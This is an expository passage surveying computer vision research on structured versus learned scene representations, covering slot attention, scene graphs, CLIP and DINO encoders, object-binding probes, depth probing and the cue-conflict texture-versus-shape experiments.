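Yuille and Liu argue for structure mainly by counting possible images. They consider a graphics program that draws a single object, with only 13 settings for things like camera position, lighting and surface texture. If each setting has 1,000 possible values, the program can draw 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different images. A dataset of a billion images would contain one in 10³⁰ of them. A person who takes in 30 images a second also sees only about a billion a year. There are even more possible images of scenes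 with several objects, some partly hiding others.

So no dataset can include every combination, and Yuille and Liu see some known failures as early signs of this problem. In one case, researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle. The network labeled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird, presumably because people hold guitars more often than monkeys do, and birds are common in jungles.

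The proposed remedy is compositionality, in which the system learns elementary parts and the rules for combining them. If a system could learn the effect of each of the 13 settings separately, it would need to learn 13 × 1,000 = 13,000 values instead of 10³⁹ combinations. It could then interpret combinations it had never encountered.

The count doesn't prove that ordinary networks will fail, because a classifier needs examples only of the differences that matter to its rule. A BagNet, for example, ignores layout, so it handles an astronomical number of arrangements missing from its training data. The argument is stronger when the correct answer depends on the combination, as when the question is which side of the cow the child is on. Even then, it doesn't show that a network couldn't learn the factors separately without a designer's help. Yuille and Liu say only that deep networks "in their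 current forms" are highly unlikely to cope, and they make an exception for tasks such as reading medical scans, where the surroundings of an organ vary little.

Yuille and Liu also acknowledge that compositional models are hard to build. The system has to learn both the parts and the rules for combining them, and researchers do not agree on what form the rules should take. Analysis by synthesis also needs a good model of how images arise, and in 2018 good ones existed only for a few subjects, such as faces, letters and regular textures.

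### Full interpretation of minimal images

Experiments on very small images offer evidence that people use parts and relations. In 2016 Ullman, Assif, Fetaya and Harari showed people patches of photographs and cropped or blurred each patch in 20% steps until fewer than half could name the object. A minimal image is a patch that people can still recognize but that becomes unrecognizable after any further step. Each person could see only one patch from each photograph, so the study needed more than 15,000 participants. At the last step, recognition fell by an average of 71 percentage points for people but only 14 points for the computer vision systems tested on the same patches.

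People who recognized a minimal image could also point out its parts, about eight per image. In a patch showing a man in a suit, they could identify the knot of the tie, both its edges and the line where the shirt met the jacket. Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017), in *Full interpretation of minimal images*, built a model to do the same, a task they call full interpretation. For each kind of patch, the model has a list of parts (points, contours or regions) and a list of relations that should hold between them. To interpret a new patch, it finds several candidates for each part and scores different combinations by how well they satisfy the relations.

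Ben-Yosef and colleagues looked for useful relations by comparing each minimal image with its unrecognizable smaller version and noting which relations were missing from the smaller one. They also compared minimal images with patches of other things that a deep network had mistaken for the same object. The final list had 14 relations, including whether two contours are parallel, whether one continues into another and whether a point lies inside a region. They then measured how much the parts identified by the model overlapped with those marked by a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of the model that used only local appearance and relative position scored 0.40 to 0.56 across four kinds of patch. Using the full list raised the scores to between 0.59 and 0.66, while the overlap between two people's markings was 0.75 to 0.84.

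The model also reproduced the sharp drop in recognition. The table gives the difference in recognition rate between minimal images and their slightly reduced versions.

| | Horse's head | Man in a suit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Interpretation model | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 19-layer CNN | 0.20 | 0.37 |

This comparison is weaker evidence for relations than it seems, because people had selected the patches. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) repeated the search with a BagNet, using the network's own accuracy to choose the crops. The network's recognition then dropped by 0.99, so a network can show a sharp drop even without access to global shape. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops in a network. People and networks do need different evidence, however. *Minimal Images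 in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that the smallest patches networks could recognize differed from the human ones in size and location.

Ben-Yosef and colleagues ran a stronger test that changed one relation at a time. They turned minimal images into simple sketches that people could still recognize, then altered a single contour to remove a relation the model relied on. When they smoothed away the sharp corners in the outline of a tie, recognition fell by an average of 41 percentage points across five pairs of sketches. All the other relations they tested this way also mattered. These results show that human vision uses such relations in very small patches, but they do not show whether a machine must have them built in.

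### Scene-graph generation

One way to build structure into a machine is to make it output a scene graph. The standard method has two stages. A detector first draws a box around each object and assigns it a category. A second network then takes each ordered pair of boxes and chooses a relation for it from a fixed list, or "none". If box *b_i* has category *c_i* and the relation from object *i* to object *j* is *r_ij*, the probability of the whole graph *G* is

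P(G | I) = Π_i P(c_i | b_i, I) × Π_(i≠j) P(r_ij | c_i, c_j, b_i, b_j, I).

For the beach photograph, the detector might return boxes for the cow, the child and the hat. These three objects form six ordered pairs, and the second network would ideally label (child, hat) as "wears" and (child, cow) as "in front of".

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of objects. An average Visual Genome photograph has 21 objects, which make 21 × 20 = 420 ordered pairs, but only 18 labeled relationships. The network therefore trains mostly on pairs labeled "none", including many where a relation such as "left of" is true but unlabeled. And because the formula treats each pair separately, the network can predict both that the cow is in front of the child and that the child is in front of the cow.

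The second factor also includes the categories *c_i* and *c_j*, so the network can predict a relation from the objects' names alone, just as a program can predict grass from the presence of a cow. If the hat were on the cow's head, the network might still predict "wears" for the child and the hat.

### Answering a CLEVR question with a program

A scene description is most useful when a program can calculate with it. Much of the work on this idea uses CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with three to ten objects on a plain background. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colors. These 15 attribute values combine to make 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object, a small example of the economy Yuille and Liu have in mind.

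A symbolic system answers a question about such a scene in three steps. A vision network turns the image into a table of objects, a language network turns the question into a short program, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program on the table. Suppose the vision network produces this table:

| Object | Shape | Size | Material | Color | Place from left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube | large | rubber | red | 1 |
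| 2 | cylinder | small | metal | red | 2 |
| 3 | sphere | large | metal | gray | 3 |
| 4 | cube | small | rubber | blue | 4 |
| 5 | sphere | large | rubber | red | 5 |

The question is "How many small things have the same color as the cube left of the large metal sphere?" The program runs as follows:

1. Find the large metal sphere: object 3.
2. Find everything to its left: objects 1 and 2.
3. Keep the cubes: object 1.
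4. Find other objects of the same color: objects 2 and 5.
5. Keep the small ones: object 2.
6. Count them: 1.

The steps work for any table of this kind, so the system needs no training on this particular combination of objects. Its mistakes are also easy to trace. If the vision network recorded the cylinder as brown, step 4 would return only object 5 and the answer would be 0. Anyone reading the intermediate results could find the wrong entry in the table.

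By 2018, systems of this kind answered nearly all CLEVR questions correctly. But CLEVR suits them unusually well, since its designers chose a set of attributes in advance and every question uses only those. The table has no column for a scratch on the cube or the direction of a shadow, so no program can answer a question about either. Neural module networks relax this restriction somewhat. They also assemble a program for each question, but each step is a small network that works on image features instead of a table. Yuille and Liu report that in their group's tests, modules trained together still did their intended jobs, such as selecting everything red.

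### Slot attention

Scene graphs and CLEVR tables require a person to specify the categories and attributes. Slot attention requires only that the representation be a set of separate vectors, and training determines what each one describes. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a module that groups an encoder's patch vectors into a small number of slots, ideally one per object.

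Let x_1, …, x_N be the patch vectors and s_1, …, s_K the slots. The module draws the starting value of every slot at random from the same bell-shaped distribution, whose mean and spread it learns in training. The random start is necessary, because identical slots would receive identical updates and never separate. The module then repeats four steps, usually three times:

1. It computes a key k_i and a value v_i from each patch vector, and a query q_j from each slot, using learned weights.
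2. It divides each patch's attention among the slots:

   a(i, j) = exp(k_i · q_j / √D) / Σ_l exp(k_i · q_l / √D),

   where *D* is the length of the keys and queries and the sum runs over the slots.
3. It computes a weighted mean of the patch values for each slot:

   u_j = Σ_i w(i, j) v_i, with w(i, j) = a(i, j) / Σ_m a(m, j),

   where the last sum runs over the patches.
4. It updates each slot from its old value and u_j, using a gated recurrent unit, a small network that controls how much of the old value remains. A further small network then refines the result.

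The sum in step 2 is the main difference from a vision transformer. In a vision transformer, each query's attention is spread over the patches, so several queries can concentrate on the cow and none on the child. In slot attention, the weights for each patch sum to 1 across the slots, so if one slot gets more of a patch, the others get less. Researchers describe this as slots competing.

Suppose there are two slots, A and B, and three patches, which show the cow's flank, the cow's head and the child's hat. The second and third columns give example scores k_i · q_j / √D.

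| Patch | Score for A | Score for B | Attention from A | Attention from B | Weight in A's mean | Weight in B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Head | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Hat | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

After one round, 86% of slot A's update comes from the cow and 65% of slot B's comes from the child. The new slots produce new queries, which can make the division sharper in the next round. Locatello and colleagues compare the method to soft k-means, a clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to cluster centers and moving the centers. Unlike soft k-means, slot attention learns how to measure similarity and how to update the slots.

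To train the module without labels, they added a decoder that turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask marking where that picture should appear. The system adds the pictures together, weighted by their masks, and training reduces the squared difference between the result and the original image. Because there are few slots and the decoder handles them one at a time, giving each object its own slot is an efficient way to reconstruct the image.

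On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, the masks scored 98.8% for matching the true objects on the adjusted Rand index, where random grouping scores 0 and a perfect match 100%. A baseline that replaced slot attention with an ordinary network scored 60.4%. The grouping worked as well on gray versions of the scenes, so it did not depend on color there. But the score was 69.4% on flat white shapes against black, compared with 91.3% on similar shapes with colors.

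Since all slots start from the same distribution and share the same weights, any slot can hold any object, and users can add slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, then tested with 11 slots on scenes of up to ten. The masks remained accurate, and extra rounds of attention improved them. This is direct evidence that the method generalizes to larger scenes, but only with the same simple kinds of object and plain background. Locatello and colleagues expected it to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds.

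### DINOSAUR and natural images

Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, tested slot attention on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that often contain dozens of objects. It did about as well as cutting each photograph into regular blocks. They attribute this to the training objective. When a slot is trained to reproduce the pixels of a cow on a beach, matching broad areas of color reduces the error most at first, and the brown of the hide may be closer to wet sand than to the cow's white muzzle. Even with a stronger encoder, a pretrained vision transformer, reconstructing pixels led to striped masks that ignored the objects.

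Their system, DINOSAUR, changes what the slots have to reconstruct. The target is a set of patch vectors from DINO, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. If *h* is the set of target vectors, training minimizes

‖y − h‖², with y = Σ_k m_k ⊙ ŷ_k,

where ŷ_k is the set of vectors decoded from slot *k*, m_k is the slot's mask, and ⊙ multiplies each patch's vector by the mask's value there. DINO's vectors tend to be similar across an object even when its colors vary. A slot that covers the whole cow can therefore reconstruct them with little error, while one that mixes hide and sand cannot.

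DINOSAUR was the first system to use slots to find objects in unrestricted photographs without any labels. It correctly located at least one object in 67% of COCO images, compared with 59% for the better of two earlier methods that did not use slots. But its masks were rough. For each labeled object in COCO, the best-matching mask had an average overlap of 28% or 32%, depending on the decoder. The transformer decoder, which handled slots jointly, tended to put objects of the same kind, such as two cows, in one slot. A simple decoder that handled slots separately was better at telling such objects apart.

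The reconstruction target mattered most. An encoder trained from scratch worked about as well as the pretrained one, as long as the slots were trained to reconstruct pretrained features, and features from three other label-free training methods worked nearly as well as DINO's. Clustering DINO's vectors without slots also gave better masks than the older slot systems. This complicates the case for built-in structure, because much of the information about which patches belong together came from an encoder not designed around objects. Later researchers have kept the pretrained targets and changed other parts of the system. *QASA* (2026) describes work on decoders and training strategies, including decoders based on image-generating diffusion models.

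### What structure promises and what it may discard

Supporters of built-in structure expect it to improve generalization to new combinations and reduce the training data needed, because a system can reuse what it knows about each object. Slots provide only part of this benefit. They separate objects from one another, but nothing in the algorithm separates an object's color from its shape inside a slot, so a system could still fail on a familiar shape in an unfamiliar color.

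Errors should also be easier to inspect. A user can look at a slot's mask and see that it covers both the cow and the child, just as a reader of a CLEVR program can find the wrong table entry. Yuille and Liu add that engineers could use a model's explicit structure to search for its weak points, as they do with aircraft. Yuille and Liu consider such searches important because a random test set can cover only a tiny fraction of possible scenes, and rare failures may be the most serious.

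The standing objection is that a fixed structure may discard information a task needs. DINOSAUR compresses 196 patch vectors into seven slots on COCO, and later stages cannot use anything the slots omit. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) found that a language model captioned images and answered questions about them better with ordinary patch vectors than with any of their slots.

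There is also no single correct way to divide a scene. A chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and four legs, and a reconstruction objective does not favor the division that a later question will require. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tried to provide both levels by arranging slots in a hierarchy of objects and parts, but their two models located only 2.2% and 1.7% of the parts that people had marked in photographs. They suggest that still images may not contain enough information to determine what counts as a part, and that motion, language or interaction with objects could help.

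Some supporters of built-in structure no longer try to describe the whole scene. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like scene interpretation by a guided counterstream processing*, argue that extracting a scene's full structure is infeasible and often unnecessary. Their model builds a partial description step by step, and instructions from higher stages direct each step according to the current goal. To find out who is wearing the hat, such a system would look for the hat and then for the head beneath it, and it could leave the sea and the cow's legs out of the description.

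## The view that rich representations emerge from broader training

DINOSAUR relied on pretrained vectors from an encoder that had no slots, and some researchers conclude that nobody needs to design the structure. On this view, networks learn shortcuts because predicting labels requires so little information about an image, and a network that has to predict more about an image will represent more of it. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to objects in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* They argue that training can produce information about which patches belong together without slots, because that information helps a network make predictions about an image.

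### Matching images to captions

One broader task is to match photographs with their captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs. Each training step uses a batch of *N* pairs:

1. The image encoder turns each photograph into one vector, the text encoder does the same for each caption, and the program scales all the vectors to length 1.
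2. The program takes the dot product of every image vector with every caption vector and multiplies it by a learned constant. This gives a score s_ij for image *i* and caption *j*.
3. For each image, the loss is −log(exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)), which is small when the true caption scores well above the others. The program computes the same loss for each caption over all the images and averages the two.

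Suppose the beach photograph scores 5 with its own caption, 3 with "a brown cow in a meadow" and 1 with "a container ship". The true caption gets a probability of 0.87, and the loss is 0.14. Without the meadow caption, the probability would be 0.98 and the loss 0.02. The meadow caption therefore pushes the network to encode the beach and the child as well as the cow. A caption that put the red hat on the cow would push it to encode who is wearing what, but few batches of web captions contain one so close to the true caption. Matching captions thus requires more information about the image than predicting a label does, though not necessarily a full account of the scene.

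SigLIP, a later Google system, classifies each combination of image and caption separately as a match or a mismatch. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−z_ij(s_ij + b))), where z_ij is +1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and *b* is a learned constant. Its successor, SigLIP 2, was trained on more than 40 billion pairs. All these systems can classify photographs without further training. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the caption whose vector best matches the photograph's.

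### Matching views of the same image

Self-distillation needs no text. It trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's own. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, describe the current version of the method, which keeps the main objectives of DINOv2:

1. The program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from a photograph.
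2. The teacher processes the large crops and the student processes all ten. Each network converts its class token into probabilities over a large set of learned groups that have no names.
3. The loss for a pair of crops is −Σ_c P_teacher(c) · log P_student(c), which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.
4. The program also hides some patches of the large crops from the student. At each hidden patch, the student has to match the output that the teacher computed from the complete crop.
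5. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, then moves the teacher's weights slightly toward the student's.

Further terms spread the outputs apart, because otherwise both networks could agree perfectly by producing the same output for every photograph.

A small crop of the cow's muzzle must therefore lead to the same groups as a crop of the whole animal, and the student has to fill in a hidden patch of the hat from the child's head and the sky around it. But a texture that appears in every crop would also help match the crops, so the objective does not rule out shortcuts.

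Longer training can even damage dense features, the separate vectors a network produces for each patch of an image. Siméoni and colleagues trained a network with 6.7 billion weights on a collection that included 1.7 billion selected Instagram photographs. Its ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but after about 200,000 steps its patch vectors became less useful for marking out objects and ended up worse than they were early in training. The patch vectors had grown more similar to the class token, the vector that describes the whole image.

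The remedy, Gram anchoring, adds the loss

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

where the rows of X_S are the student's patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and those of X_G come from an earlier copy of the teacher. Each entry of X Xᵀ is the similarity between two patches. The term keeps the pattern of similarities close to the earlier one but lets the vectors themselves change. On ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined and named objects, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 50.3% to 55.7%, while ImageNet accuracy slipped only from 88.2% to 88.0%. The term does not specify any objects, so this is still far from a slot or a scene graph. But the designers had to protect the spatial information deliberately, since the broader task did not preserve it.

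### Turning an image generator into a classifier

Generative training teaches a network to produce images or missing parts of them. A masked autoencoder (MAE) reconstructs the pixels of hidden patches. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from a photograph, usually with the caption as a guide, and can then generate a new image from pure noise.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used diffusion models to classify photographs:

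1. Add a random amount of noise to the test image.
2. For each category, have the model restore the image with the prompt "A bad photo of a cow", "A bad photo of a horse" and so on.
3. Measure the squared difference between each restored image and the original.
4. Repeat with other amounts of noise, average the differences with more weight on the low-noise cases, and choose the category with the smallest average.

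In symbols, the chosen category is the *k* that minimizes the average of

w_t · ‖x − x̃(x_t, k, t)‖²,

where *x* is the original image, x_t is the image with noise level *t*, x̃ is the restored image and w_t is the weight for that noise level. This average approximates how improbable the image is, given the category. The method is thus a simple kind of analysis by synthesis, with a category in place of a full scene and equal prior probabilities for all categories. It is also slow, because a task with 1,000 categories requires at least 1,000 restorations per image.

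Jaini and colleagues also gave image generators ambiguous pictures. The models restored the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck facing left when prompted for a duck, and as a rabbit facing right when prompted for a rabbit. They therefore placed the parts of each animal where people see them. However, the models were much worse than people at recognizing rotated images and also struggled to generate them.

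### Shape bias in larger and generative models

The best-known early evidence for this view came from cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among a model's answers that match either category, shape bias is the share that match the shape. Jaini and colleagues compared several models' shape bias and their accuracy on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs.

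| Classifier | Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 21% | 56% |
| ViT-L | Labels, larger version of ImageNet | 42% | 73% |
| ViT-22B | Labels, 4 billion images | 87% | 80% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per category | Captions | 57% | 71% |
| CLIP, one prompt per category | Captions | 80% | 55% |
| Parti | Image generation | 92% | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion | Image generation | 93% | 69% |
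| Imagen | Image generation | 99% | 71% |

People's shape bias averaged 96%. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) presented ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, as the most human-like model so far in its balance of shape and texture. ViT-22B was trained on labels, so a model can develop a high shape bias without a training task that goes beyond them. Changing only CLIP's prompts moved its shape bias by 23 points, so the score does not measure the encoder alone. The prompts that produced the lower shape bias produced higher accuracy.

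The generators may also score highly simply because diffusion training pushes them toward the coarse content of an image, since noise hides fine texture more than broad outlines. Jaini and colleagues tested this by adding diffusion-style noise to the training images of an ordinary ResNet-50. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they added noise to the test images too, although its accuracy on unusual images then fell from 56% to 43%. Imagen also classified images at only 64 by 64 pixels, which removes much of the texture. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) found that blurring the test images, with no new training, made most models' errors more like people's.

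To isolate the effect of the training objective, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 versions of one network on the same data. They varied only a weight α, from only classifying images (α = 0) to only modeling which images are probable (α = 1). Shape bias and five other measures of similarity to people all peaked between these extremes, often near α = 0.5. Generative training can therefore make a network more human-like, but only when combined with learning to classify.

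The Configural Shape Score, which tests recognition from the arrangement of parts, gives a more direct comparison for the newer encoders. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) recorded scores of 78% for a SigLIP encoder and 24% for a label-trained transformer with similar ImageNet accuracy.

### The same-object probe

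Li and colleagues tested whether encoders separate objects such as the child and the cow. Their probe takes the vectors of two patches and predicts whether both lie on the same object. They trained it on ADE20K, whose outlines supply the correct answers. For patch vectors *x* and *y*, the probe computes

P(same object) = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The learned matrices W₁ and W₂ reduce each patch vector to a much shorter one, and the dot product then measures how well the two short vectors match. A probe that scored each patch separately and added the scores did much worse. That is understandable, since a patch of hide and a patch of hat may each be typical of some object without belonging to the same one.

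Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always guessing "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. For each of four large transformers, the table shows the probe's best accuracy at any layer and the share of this baseline's errors that it eliminated.

| Encoder | Training | Accuracy | Baseline errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised transformer | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 42% |
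| CLIP | Captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | Pixel reconstruction | 76.3% | 14% |

The four encoders have similar architectures, so training must account for much of the difference. But broader training tasks did not always give richer vectors. The network trained only on labels did slightly better than CLIP. MAE, which has to reconstruct whole images, did worst. A larger DINOv2 network also scored a little lower, at 88.8%.

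The probe could succeed just by recognizing categories, since a cow patch and a child patch must belong to different objects. To check this, Li and colleagues compared it with a probe that first assigned each patch to a category, and found that comparing patches directly was more accurate. They also made a test image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe could largely tell the cars apart, but in later layers it increasingly grouped all three together. The encoder thus seems to contain information about individual objects in its middle layers and then replace some of it with information about categories.

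Two patches from the same object are usually close together, which makes the overall accuracy hard to interpret. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the result depends on the distance *d* between patches on the same object. The probability that a probe linked them closely followed

P(same | d) = a · exp(−d/λ) + c.

For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches (roughly 90 pixels) and *c* was about 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. On ADE20K, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of pairs on objects that covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more.

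The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate two objects of the same kind than two objects of different kinds, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size. A cow that fills half the photograph is therefore a hard case, as are two cows side by side. Singal found the same decline with distance in CLIP, but almost no same-object signal in MAE. These encoders do contain grouping information that nobody built in, but it is strongest within small regions, and an object's global shape depends on regions that are far apart.

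### Depth and three-dimensional layout

Encoders trained on flat images might not represent depth, such as whether the child or the cow is nearer the camera. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict the depth of every pixel from frozen encoders. The table shows how many pixels had a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. For single objects, the probe predicted only relative depth, on a scale from 0 to 1.

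| Encoder | Training | Indoor scenes | Single objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 94.8% | 71.4% |
| DeiT III | Labels | 89.6% | 64.9% |
| Stable Diffusion | Image generation | 82.6% | 51.9% |
| MAE | Pixel reconstruction | 70.2% | 35.2% |
| SigLIP | Captions | 65.3% | 35.9% |
| CLIP | Captions | 51.7% | 24.0% |

DINOv2 did better than MiDaS, an encoder trained specifically to estimate depth, which reached 79% on indoor scenes. El Banani and colleagues call this result surprising, because nothing in self-distillation obviously rewards encoding depth. With CLIP, the probe's depth maps were blurry and seemed to reflect general rules such as "floor pixels are close". A probe can learn such rules from its own training data, so moderate accuracy on rooms is weak evidence about the encoder. Objects photographed from many angles offer fewer such regularities.

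Training on captions does not fully explain CLIP's low score. A convolutional version trained on captions reached 78% on indoor scenes, while a transformer trained on the same collection reached 52%. El Banani and colleagues could not trace the weakness to any single factor and caution that the public encoders they compared differ in data and training method as well as objective.

They also tested whether an encoder gives the same point on an object similar vectors from different viewpoints. For each point in one photograph, they found the most similar vector in another and checked whether it marked the same place. With DINOv2's final features, 92% of matches were correct when the viewpoint changed by less than 30 degrees, but only 35% were correct at 90 to 120 degrees. With features from one stage of Stable Diffusion, accuracy fell from 91% to 11%. Those features matched chair legs to chair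 legs, but after a large change of viewpoint the match was often the wrong leg, apparently depending on which side of the picture the leg was on. The vectors seem to combine the kind of part with its position in the flat image, without fully representing the chair in three dimensions.

Newer encoders have improved on these results, but the pattern is the same. Siméoni and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on each encoder, so the depth errors here can't be compared with those from the larger probes above.

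| Encoder | Depth error, indoor scenes | Correct matches across views |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.31 m | 64.4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.37 m | 60.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.49 m | 49.4% |
| Perception Encoder | 0.59 m | 39.9% |

SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder both train on captions, with far more data than CLIP had, but still trail the DINO family. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) also ranked the DINO family first and SigLIP 2 well below it, though it generally placed CLIP ahead of SigLIP 2. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) found that DINOv2's vectors performed poorly when a probe had to infer the three-dimensional properties of the whole scene, even though they were especially consistent across views.

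### Whether networks use what probes can read

The main objection is that a system may make little or no use of information that a probe can read, as with the birds in Kirichenko and colleagues' classifiers and the squiggles in Zhang's test.

At one layer of DINOv2, Li and colleagues isolated the part of each patch vector that the same-object probe uses and shuffled it among the image's patches. They then retrained the final stage of a system that outlines separate objects. The average overlap between its outlines and the true ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead used the true outlines to replace that part with its average across each object's patches, the overlap rose to 37.0%. Shuffling also raised DINOv2's own training loss from 0.618 to 0.675, which suggests that its training objective favors learning this information.

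This is better evidence than a probe alone, but outlining objects obviously requires grouping, so the result is weak evidence about tasks such as naming a cow or answering a question. The shuffled part may also have carried other information, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume a clean split. They do not claim to have shown that grouping improves performance on later tasks. Doshi and colleagues add evidence from recognition itself. They found that DINOv2's Configural Shape Score fell sharply when distant patches were prevented from exchanging information.

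Supporters can also reply that an encoder only has to make information available, and that a later stage will use it if its training requires it. For depth estimation, the clearest case, *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) lists several leading systems that start from DINO weights, including the Depth Anything series and VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from one or more photographs. Their developers trained them further on three-dimensional tasks, so their success shows that the pretrained weights are a good starting point, but not that an image classifier built on the same encoder would use depth information.

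For systems that answer questions about images, this view moves the problem from the vision encoder to the language model. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected DINOv2's patch vectors to several language models and found that irrelevant parts of an image could still lead to wrong answers. By intervening at different points in the system, they traced these failures mainly to the language model. They also consider the encoder's grouping imperfect, and recommend designing the encoder and language model together, with a mechanism that selects the relevant objects but keeps the rest of the visual information.

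## Whether convolutional networks really prefer texture to shape

The best-known evidence for shortcuts in image recognition comes from cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin. People classify these images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classify them by texture. Critics accept this result but dispute that the networks depend on texture when classifying ordinary photographs.

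### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared two explanations of how CNNs recognize objects. The standard explanation is that the layers build up whole shapes. The alternative is that networks learn little besides local textures, because these are enough to classify most photographs.

The researchers started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, car and cat. People and four CNNs recognized almost all of them, in color or grayscale. When the researchers reduced the objects to black silhouettes or thin outlines, the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had never trained on silhouettes or line drawings, so the unfamiliar style could also explain their errors. A better test needed images that still resembled photographs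 but combined the shape of one category with the texture of another.

Geirhos and colleagues made these images with style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2016. It runs two photographs through a trained CNN, for example one of a cat and one of elephant skin. If F_kp(x) is the response of filter *k* at position *p* to an image *x*, the method describes the image's texture by the Gram matrix

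G_kl(x) = Σ_p F_kp(x) · F_lp(x).

Each entry records how strongly two filters respond in the same places. The sum over positions discards where those places are. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image *x* to reduce

Σ_kp (F_kp(x) − F_kp(cat))² + β · Σ_kl (G_kl(x) − G_kl(skin))²,

where β sets the balance between the two terms, which in practice use different layers of the network. The finished image has the cat's contours in roughly the right places and elephant skin all over.

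The textures came from 48 photographs, three per category. The animal photographs showed patches of skin or fur. A bottle has no such distinctive surface, so the "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. The researchers made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture category, or 1,280 in all. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. The four networks had correctly classified all the source photographs.

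Ten people viewed the images in a dark booth. In each trial, a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200 milliseconds to limit further processing in the brain. The viewer had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them that there were no right or wrong answers. For the networks, they mapped ImageNet's 1,000 categories to the same 16.

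If n_s answers match the shape category and n_t match the texture category, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave an image of a cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant. Deeper and smaller CNNs gave similar results, as did one trained on a different set of photographs.

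In a control experiment, ten other people had to ignore the shape and click on the texture category, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. Another experiment used silhouettes filled with textures instead of style transfer. People again followed the shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker, so the size of that bias depends partly on how the images are made.

### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

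To find out whether the architecture or the training data made networks classify by texture, Geirhos and colleagues built a new training set, Stylized-ImageNet. They repainted each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000. A cow might have the brushwork of a seascape, so texture no longer indicated the category. They used a faster style transfer method than the one that produced the test images, so that a network could not succeed on the test merely because it had trained on images made the same way.

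A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches reached 70% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet but only 10% when trained and tested on the stylized images. ResNet-50 fell only from 93% to 79%, so classifying the stylized images mostly required information from larger regions. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. An ordinary CNN can therefore learn to follow shape without a change in architecture.

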